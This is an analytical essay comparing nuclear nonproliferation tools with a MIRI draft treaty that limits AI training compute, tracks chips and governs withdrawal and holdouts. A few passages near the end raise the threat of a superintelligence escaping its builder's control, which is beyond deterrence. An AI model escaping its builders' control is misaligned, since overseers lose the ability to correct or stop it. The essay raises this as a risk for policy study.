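None of the countries whose programmes were attacked has built a bomb so far. Fuhrmann also describes programmes that a rival seriously considered attacking and then left alone, including those of China, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All five went on to build nuclear weapons, although South Africa later dismantled its own. This contrast overstates what bombing achieved, because attackers in peacetime chose early programmes that depended on a single reactor, while several of the programmes they spared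 belonged to countries that could hit back hard.

Scholars have argued for decades about whether even the destruction of Osirak, which took less than two minutes, helped. France had sold Iraq the reactor for research. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that the CIA thought it could make about 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, while Israel thought 8. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as a significant quantity, so Iraq would have needed between one and eight years per bomb. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians who were in the building every day. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon meant moving heavy, radioactive rods about 1,200 times. France could have stopped the fuel supply as soon as the technicians noticed.

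After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back from detention to work on a secret bomb programme, which Jafar later ran. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT on Jafar's advice, because leaving would have given the secret away. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, and by August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. By one estimate, it would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

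In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the attack on Osirak started a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Reiter thinks Iraq wanted a bomb before the attack, and cites an order that Saddam reportedly gave his scientists in December 1979. That account comes from the scientist Khidhir Hamza, and several people who dealt with him have questioned his reliability.

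Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991, because enriching uranium proved so difficult. But Iraq probably would not have had one by then even with the reactor, since it had not solved several problems of weapon design and inspectors would have made the plutonium hard to obtain. The raid seems to have made a bomb harder to build but more attractive politically. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) quotes a State Department assessment from August 1981, which said the attack had set the programme back but might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon.

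Syria is the clearest success for force. Its reactor at al-Kibar had not yet started when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Syria could not easily replace the building or the North Korean help, and nobody has shown that it tried. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. Few foreign leaders complained. Because of the raid, the IAEA never saw the reactor intact and had to work from the uranium traces it found afterwards.

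*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, offers an explanation for such different outcomes. A state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive. A state that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild faster, and an attack may settle an internal debate in favour of building a weapon. She gave Iran as an example of the second kind. Fuhrmann and Kreps also expected Iran to rebuild quickly, because it had the trained people. Neither prediction has come true at Natanz or Fordow in the eighteen months since June 2025. But Braut-Hegghammer's argument also gives reason to expect a secret bomb programme, and inspectors cannot rule one out.

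Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the raids which delayed a programme came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest legal case for self-defence.

### What inspectors did in Iraq, 1991–2003

The bombing of 1991 missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme because American planners did not know it was there. Inspectors found most of what the bombing missed. The Security Council's ceasefire terms, set that April, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The terms also let inspectors go anywhere and kept a severe trade embargo in place until Iraq complied.

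Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 inspectors chased and photographed lorries carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. In September a team seized documents about weapons work, and Iraqi forces trapped it in a Baghdad car park for four days. The inspectors still got most of what they were looking for. They had the main weapons-design site, Al Atheer, demolished in 1992, and by early 1994 the last known highly enriched uranium had left the country.

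The inspectors did not find everything by themselves. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected, and Iraq, hoping to limit the damage, handed over a large store of documents. These included details of a rushed attempt to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The attempt had begun after the invasion of Kuwait and was long over by the time Iraq handed over the documents.

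The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and came back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American teams searched for more than a year and concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

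No other inspectors have dismantled so much against a government's wishes, but their circumstances were unusual. Iraq had just lost a war, it could not sell its oil freely until the Council was satisfied, and American aircraft patrolled overhead. The embargo also caused great hardship among Iraqi civilians. Although the inspectors were right in 2003, they could not convince Washington. No inspection can prove that a country the size of Iraq is hiding nothing, and Saddam's record of lying made every gap look suspicious.

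### Libya, Ukraine and the case for keeping the bomb

People cite Iraq, Libya and Ukraine as warnings against disarming. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003 in return for an end to sanctions and better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising against its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and rebels killed him. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send the Soviet warheads on its soil to Russia in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

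*The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (Högklint, 2025) argues that the present system endangers states that disarm and rewards those that build nuclear weapons. Libyan officials were already complaining in 2005 that they had gained too little from disarming. North Korean officials said in 2011 that Libya had been wrong to trust the West and give up its weapons programme, and in January 2016 North Korea used Gaddafi's "destruction" to justify its fourth nuclear test. Iran's leaders drew a similar lesson from his fall. Miller thinks the Trump–Kim summits failed partly because North Korea feared ending up like Libya.

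Such statements are weak evidence about why North Korea built the bomb. It had hidden plutonium by 1992 and tested a device in 2006, five years before Gaddafi fell. A government that has already decided to keep its weapons has good reason to cite Libya as a justification. Gaddafi's fall may still have made Kim Jong Un less willing to give up his weapons.

Neither Libya nor Ukraine gave up a working deterrent. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was years from a weapon. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Moscow controlled its use. Högklint accepts that Ukraine would have risked isolation and the loss of badly needed loans by keeping the warheads, and that Russia would probably have responded. Ukraine might have gained control of some of them with time and money,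 so it did lose something, but less than the number of warheads suggests.

Like the list of failed sanctions, the list of states attacked after disarming has a selection problem, because it leaves out those that disarmed and were left alone. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads, South Africa dismantled six bombs of its own, and South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes, and none of them has been invaded since. Libya and Iraq differed from these states in being dictatorships with a long history of conflict with the United States. North Korea and Iran fit that description too, so their leaders are not foolish to compare themselves with Gaddafi rather than with South Africa's last white president.

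Trying to build a bomb has also been dangerous. Israel bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran before any of them had one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that being close to a bomb made Iran less safe between 2023 and 2025, although its leaders probably thought until about April 2024 that it was helping them. Miller wrote that same month that Iran had crossed many red lines without triggering an attack, but the attack came fourteen months later. North Korea avoided attack while building its bomb because it could shell Seoul and had China next door. Another country seeking a bomb cannot count on having either advantage.

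So the claim that the system rewards builders is true mainly of states that finish building a bomb. Few countries seem to be acting on it. Miller noted in 2024 that no new state had acquired the bomb in more than 15 years and that none was known to be building its first. Horschig (2025), in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy*, argued that the system might even be stronger after the attack on Iran, but Horschig was writing four months before the second war began.

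Every government that disarms and is punished anyway raises *q* in the inequality above. If a leader expects sanctions or an attack either way, *p* and *q* are nearly equal and the threat gives little reason to disarm, however large *s* is. Miller thinks broken bargains will not push many new countries into starting a programme, but will make it harder to strike deals with those that have one. In 2022, for example, Iran demanded a guarantee that America would not leave the nuclear deal again. Miller suggests making sanctions relief quick and substantial, and giving Congress a say in such deals so that the next president is less likely to abandon them. Giving Congress a say would not have saved the 2015 deal, which most members opposed.

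### When each instrument has worked

Threats of sanctions have worked on states that depended on the government making the threat and had not yet committed themselves to building a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had started nuclear weapons programmes, but they had more to lose from sanctions than they had realised. The threat must also be believable, which the threat against Pakistan was not, and the target must expect the pressure to stop if it complies.

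To succeed, sanctions already in force have needed broad participation and a demand the target could accept. Both were in place for Iran by 2013, but North Korea faced broad enforcement only briefly and never agreed with Washington on how much sanctions relief it would get for how much disarmament.

Inspectors have done best when they had access to undeclared sites and intelligence from governments, and when the inspected state had something to lose by refusing them. Iraq risked a longer embargo and more bombing, and Iran after 2016 risked losing its sanctions relief. North Korea, however, lost little by shutting the IAEA out.

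Force has worked best against a single, known building that the state could not replace and would not start a war over. Al-Kibar fits that description. Iran's plants fit it only in part, because Iran already had the uranium for several bombs. Force has also tended to drive inspectors out. Iraq in 1991 was the main exception, but getting inspectors in took the defeat of Iraq's army and a united Security Council.

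## A draft AI agreement and how it would treat non-members

No binding treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September 2026 while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,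 notes that neither government has explained how this would work. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, Washington also tightened its limits on Chinese access to AI chips.

Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, people would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and bad actors would be denied access to AI. The proposal does not limit the size of model anyone may train.

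A far stricter plan appeared in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty text of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to wipe out humanity. Their agreement would halt progress towards it until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign, but want a text to exist in case that changes. (The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Scher and colleagues use the word only for AI far beyond human ability.)

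### The American and Chinese core

The United States and China would lead the agreement because they do most frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. So the two governments would have to agree with each other first and then deal with other countries.

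They would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which could admit others. Its decisions would require consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would register chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

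Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to the full agreement. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, followed by secure communication channels between officials and advance notice of very large training runs. The incident channel agreed in September resembles one of these early steps, but Trump and Xi have announced nothing like the later steps.

### Limits on training, chips and research

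| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but below those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility under monitoring |

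An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if a fast enough network connects them or they work on the same job. Members would have 120 days to find all their clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring them under monitoring.

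Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation instead. They deliberately set the limit low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. The agreement would let people keep using those models. Many are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so inspectors could not recall them. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to stop people from making these existing models much more capable.

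The plan depends on chips roughly as the NPT depends on enriched uranium. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features, and two or three firms dominate the supply of memory the processors need. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared facility. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan, which doesn't belong to the NPT, already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

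The restrictions on research have no counterpart in the NPT, which protects research for peaceful purposes. Members would have to restrict work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, that lets many small sites train a model together, or that improves AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. Their closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

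They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include it because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on chips.

### How long would a forbidden training run take?

If a training run needs *C* operations and uses *N* chips that each do *r* useful operations per second, it takes

*T* = *C* / (*N* × *r*) seconds.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the standard precision, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the maximum, sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would need 29 days.

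Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16 chips would take only two years to reach the limit. They assume that the chips are busy half the time and use less precise arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. On either estimate, a group with 16 chips would struggle to break the limit before its hardware was out of date.

Cheating with a thousand chips is more realistic. They would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price, which almost any government could afford. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure whether these services could find one with 1,000.

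Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. The draft uses an estimate from 2024 that the amount falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ after *t* years:

| Years of further progress | FLOP needed | Time on 16 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 29 days |
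| 1 | 3.3×10²³ | 20 months | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ | 7 months | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7×10²² | 10 weeks | 26 hours |
| 5 | 4.1×10²¹ | 1 week | 3 hours |

After a little over four years, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP. Unless the Technical Body had lowered the limits, anyone could then lawfully train a model that the agreement had banned at the start. To prevent this, the Body would have to keep lowering them, along with the limit on unmonitored chips, until they covered ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor such computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

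A group that cheated could also gain by waiting for better algorithms. With 16 chips, it would need five years to train a model if it started immediately. If it waited about eighteen months and then trained for eleven months, it would have an equally capable model in about two and a half years.

The table depends heavily on the rate of progress, and an estimate from 2024 may be out of date. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, it would drop below 10²² FLOP in two years instead of four. Progress can also come in jumps. Research cited by Scher and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another such jump would shorten the five years on 16 chips to about eight months. But the table also assumes that the research ban has no effect. If the ban worked perfectly, the top row would apply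 indefinitely.

Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would not by itself produce superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3 used three times that much and posed no such danger. The limit is a planning figure, like the IAEA's significant quantity, though no one understands what makes an AI model dangerous nearly as well as the IAEA understands what makes a bomb.

The limits also assume that existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could automate a large part of AI research, inspectors would have to check what people used it for as well as what they trained, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. Burnham warned in November 2026 that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, so a government adopting the draft now would have to reconsider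 whether existing models are safe to run.

### Incentives to join

In a post on the internet forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses the objection that a ban covering only its members would slow down cautious countries and let reckless ones catch up. According to the post, a non-member could cause trouble without building superintelligence itself. It could host laboratories for companies that want to escape the rules, hire away researchers, or sell cheaper AI services because its firms don't pay for compliance. Members would also have to spend money monitoring it.

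The draft would deal with non-members mainly by denying them hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines for making them. Members would also need the Technical Body's permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. That covers the processors in modern phones and laptops, so a non-member would depend on the coalition for much of its ordinary electronics. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so non-members' existing AI hardware would gradually lose its value.

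In return for joining, members could own large clusters and run existing AI models on them, as long as inspectors could check how the clusters were used. Poorer members would get technical help and access to the coalition's clusters, and would pay a smaller share of the costs. The NPT similarly offers help with nuclear energy, but computing is easier to withdraw than a reactor because the coalition could cut off a member's remote access the day that member left.

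But the reward for joining may be smaller than it looks, because the draft lets non-members rent chips in member countries over the internet, under the same monitoring as everyone else. A small country that can rent all the computing it needs has little reason to accept inspectors and research laws at home. Scher and colleagues say that members could ban such rentals if necessary. A ban would strengthen the incentive to join, but it would also push non-members to find chips that nobody monitors.

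Trade penalties would add to the pressure. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes banning imports of AI services from non-members and restricting the materials they need to make chips. The import ban would also protect members' own companies from cheaper competitors. Members could then add broader sanctions and visa bans. The team thinks most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China and would join to protect that trade. This matches Miller's finding that threats of sanctions over nuclear programs work best on states that depend on the country making the threats. The penalties would not help much with a state that trades little with the United States or China.

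Rules against assistance would apply to people and companies as well as governments. A member would have to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping prohibited research, including research abroad. The MIRI team wants researchers to know that they risk arrest if they move to a non-member to continue such work. It also suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire away. In the 1990s, the United States and its partners similarly funded civilian work for Soviet nuclear scientists.

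Nuclear history strongly supports such rules. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network relied on companies in several NPT member countries. If members had enforced a rule covering private suppliers everywhere, they might have shut down parts of the network sooner. However, Khan himself worked in Pakistan, which had not joined the treaty, and the AI rules would not reach researchers who were citizens of a non-member country and stayed there.

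### Protective actions

If denial and sanctions failed, members could take what the draft calls protective actions against members or non-members. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft requires credible evidence that the target is working on superintelligence or is about to start, and treats force as a last resort. It forbids members from using such an action to overthrow a government or take territory. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

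Under the draft, anyone who breaks the limits on training without permission is also assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The NPT has no comparable rule for enrichment, so Iran can still insist that its programme is peaceful. Under the AI draft, a government that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP could not overcome that assumption by saying the model was for medical research, unless the Technical Body had approved an exception.

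A member could act on its own judgement, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. This avoids the kind of veto that has protected North Korea and Iran at the UN Security Council, but it means that using force would require less approval than an inspection. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory or an ally's, but neither could block an attack by the other. If the Council also needs consensus to find that an attack was unjustified, as its general rules suggest, the attacker could veto the finding. A government that wanted to inspect first but could not get consent might have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

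The legal basis for attacking non-members is also weaker than the draft implies. It relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and Scher and colleagues argue that the speed of the threat may require states to act early. A promise not to retaliate binds only the states that made it, and the Charter overrides other treaties that conflict with it. A non-member whose data centre was bombed could therefore make the same complaint Iran made in June 2025. The traditional test in Iran's case was whether an Iranian attack was imminent. Under the draft, it is enough that a forbidden AI project is imminent, which could be years before the project threatens anyone. A court that accepted that superintelligence would kill everyone might also accept acting this early, but governments that doubt the danger would not.

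### North Korea and Iran as precedents

The MIRI Technical Governance Team calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with countries that seek dangerous technology. It says that North Korea left the NPT, built nuclear weapons and suffered "crippling sanctions", and that Iran is trying to build them while still a member, so opponents have repeatedly sabotaged its programme. The team says AI is similar in many ways and different in others.

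North Korea and Iran are fair evidence that other states will punish a holdout, but much weaker evidence that the punishment works. North Korea's arsenal kept growing under sanctions, and Iran recovered from sabotage within months. The description of Iran is also too confident, because before the 2025 strikes American intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building a bomb.

Scher and colleagues are more careful. They state that a precedent shows a measure is possible, but that the measure may still fail. They cite the UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet worm, the June 2025 strikes, and the inspections and bombing of Iraq in the 1990s as precedents for protective actions. They also cite the 2006 sanctions on North Korea to show that a state can still face penalties after leaving a treaty, but acknowledge that these did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

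Scher and colleagues also hold their agreement to a higher standard than the NPT, which has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without stopping it. They think a single superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so the agreement would have to prevent even one. Members would therefore have to help each other stop non-members from building one, or at least not interfere. The NPT's nuclear powers promise only not to help other countries build the bomb.

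### Three ways to leave

The draft lets members withdraw, but on much harder terms than the NPT does. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop, recommends an easier exit from a similar agreement.

| | NPT | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Three months | Twelve months | Four months |
| Grounds | "Extraordinary events" that threaten the state's supreme interests | The same | Extraordinary events |
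| Hardware | The state can keep it | Large chip clusters and chipmaking machines must leave the country or be disabled | No special rule |
| After leaving | No penalty in the treaty | Still exposed to protective actions | No special rule |
| Duration | Permanent since 1995 | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker AI developers have not, and that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips. In this scenario, a non-member acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That is fairly short for a treaty, since about 28% of the 86 agreements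 in a study Finke cites had a shorter notice period. If no non-member could compete, Finke would leave out the exit clause.

The two proposals set different notice periods because they protect different states. Finke's notice period is short enough for a law-abiding member to leave before an outsider overtakes it. Scher and colleagues want a long one so that the remaining members can make sure the departing state is harmless. They expect to deal with an ambitious outsider by denying it chips and, if necessary, attacking its data centres, so no member should need to leave to keep up.

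Finke's four-month notice period also depends on a much higher training limit than the draft's. Finke assumes that a run at the limit needs one of today's largest data centres. A thousand chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and a room for them takes far less time to fit out than a large data centre. By Finke's reasoning, the notice period would then have to be much shorter, and Finke recognises that it should shrink if the rules cover smaller data centres.

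For the same reason, twelve months' notice would offer little protection by itself. A departing state with a thousand hidden chips could finish twelve runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another, before its notice expired. The draft protects against this by requiring the state to give up its chips while inspectors are still present. But it sets no deadlines within the year, so a state could leave the most important sites until last.

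### Which nuclear failures the exit rules address

North Korea kept its reactor and plutonium plant when it left the NPT. The draft's dismantling rule is meant to prevent this. It goes further than Pierre Goldschmidt's proposal that inspections continue after a state leaves, because it would remove the equipment that inspectors would otherwise have to watch.

A state that leaves because it wants to build forbidden AI would probably refuse to hand over its chips, just as North Korea ignored the safeguards that were meant to outlast its membership. The handover rule would still help, because other members would see the refusal early and have months to respond before the exit took effect. North Korea's refusal was obvious too, but the treaty did not specify a response. The draft explicitly keeps former members subject to protective actions, which other members could take without waiting for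 a Security Council vote.

The draft also leaves open the loophole North Korea claimed in 2003, because it does not cover suspended withdrawal notices. A government could give notice, suspend it after eleven months in return for concessions, and later claim that it needed to wait only one more month to withdraw. A sentence requiring a new twelve-month notice period after any suspension would prevent this.

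Harsh exit terms could also encourage secret cheating. A member that announced its departure would spend a year under close watch while its rivals decided whether to bomb it, whereas one that hid a thousand chips might train for 29 days before anyone noticed. Finke makes the related point that states are more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little freedom. The draft tries to reduce the temptation by making cheating easier to detect. Once the Executive Council has approved an inspection, the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the 2015 Iran deal.

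None of this deals well with the failure that ended the Iran deal, the departure of its most powerful member. If the United States or China left the AI agreement, the other would have to make it give up most of its AI industry, and could not safely attack it if it refused, because both have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The two countries could install switches in each other's data centres that permanently disable the chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left. Iran had no comparable remedy when the United States left its deal in 2018. But each of these measures would let a rival government shut down much of a country's AI, even during a dispute unrelated to the agreement.

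## Could an AI agreement live with holdouts?

The NPT has had holdouts since it came into force. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left, yet nearly all members have kept their promises. Whether an AI agreement could also survive holdouts depends on two things that differ a good deal between AI and uranium: how easily a non-member could build what the agreement forbids, and how much harm a single success would do.

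### Chips compared with uranium

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries have ore, and a determined state can build centrifuges | A few companies make the best chips, and nobody else has matched them |
| Visibility | Plants are easy to hide but leave traces of uranium | Only very large data centres are easy to find, and training leaves no traces |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them |
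| Deterrence after one success | The threat of retaliation can stop a government from using a bomb | The threat is useless against an AI that its owner does not control |

North Korea mines its own uranium and built its own centrifuge halls, but no country has built an equivalent domestic supply chain for advanced AI chips. Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, and the remaining 18% to all other countries combined. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while Iran's uranium enriched to 60% will keep indefinitely.

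The difficulty is the number of chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. A thousand of them, or one in 23,000 of that year's expected output, could complete a training run at the draft agreement's limit in about a month.

A thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw roughly 1.4 megawatts including cooling, no more than an ordinary factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the point of manufacture instead of searching for secret data centres. It also warns that a state could split a large training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. In 1992 the IAEA's chemists could date North Korea's secret plutonium work from residue in a glove box. A training run may leave no comparable evidence, because the owner can copy the result to a disk and wipe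 the machines.

The disk could be small. GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in November 2026, is built on a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Hackers who could steal $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange might well be able to steal a file that size.

Developers can also copy much of a model's ability without stealing it. In distillation, they ask a stronger model many questions and train their own on its answers. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. But safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the reason Z.AI's next flagship model is late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).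 If every member really stopped building stronger models, a holdout would have nothing new to copy. The danger would be that a member kept a secret model and it was stolen.

The deepest difference between nuclear and AI holdouts is whether deterrence can still work after the technology is built. Kim Jong Un can own sixty warheads and never fire one, and the threat of retaliation gives him good reason not to. Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that escapes its builder's control. Punishing the country that built it would come too late, so threats would have to stop the government from building it, and threats failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

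### How American chip controls have held up

American limits on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a trial of the draft's main tool. They are a harsh test, because China is a huge buyer with a chip industry of its own. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives these estimates:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | Likely range |
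|---|---|---|
| Rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Slightly more than half of China's total came from smuggling and foreign rentals, the two channels that the controls failed to close. Without the rented chips, China has about 9% of the world total that ChinaTalk uses, close to Epoch AI's 10%.

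The smuggling figures are rough. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, but thought the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It started from the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then guessed what share of all smuggling had been noticed, with a central guess of a quarter. A second method, based on estimated sales on China's black market, gave a similar answer. Other estimates also agree, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because both Epoch AI and ChinaTalk borrowed parts of their method from CNAS.

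The individual cases are large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on most of these allegations. In separate evidence from customs records, China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports.

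Renting was simpler because for years it was mostly legal. A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule was written to prevent companies from getting around existing limits through third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too.

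Under the rule, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. That many chips could reach the draft agreement's training limit in 38 days, so the American threshold would be far too high for a halt. It may still be low enough to slow China's leading companies. The developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing, according to The Business Times. It is too early to know how many data centres will comply.

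The controls have worked best at limiting China's ability to make chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

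Washington has also repeatedly loosened its own controls. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce Biden's worldwide licensing system. It banned sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. That December it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the most powerful AI chip ever cleared for China. Eleven months later it tightened the rules again.

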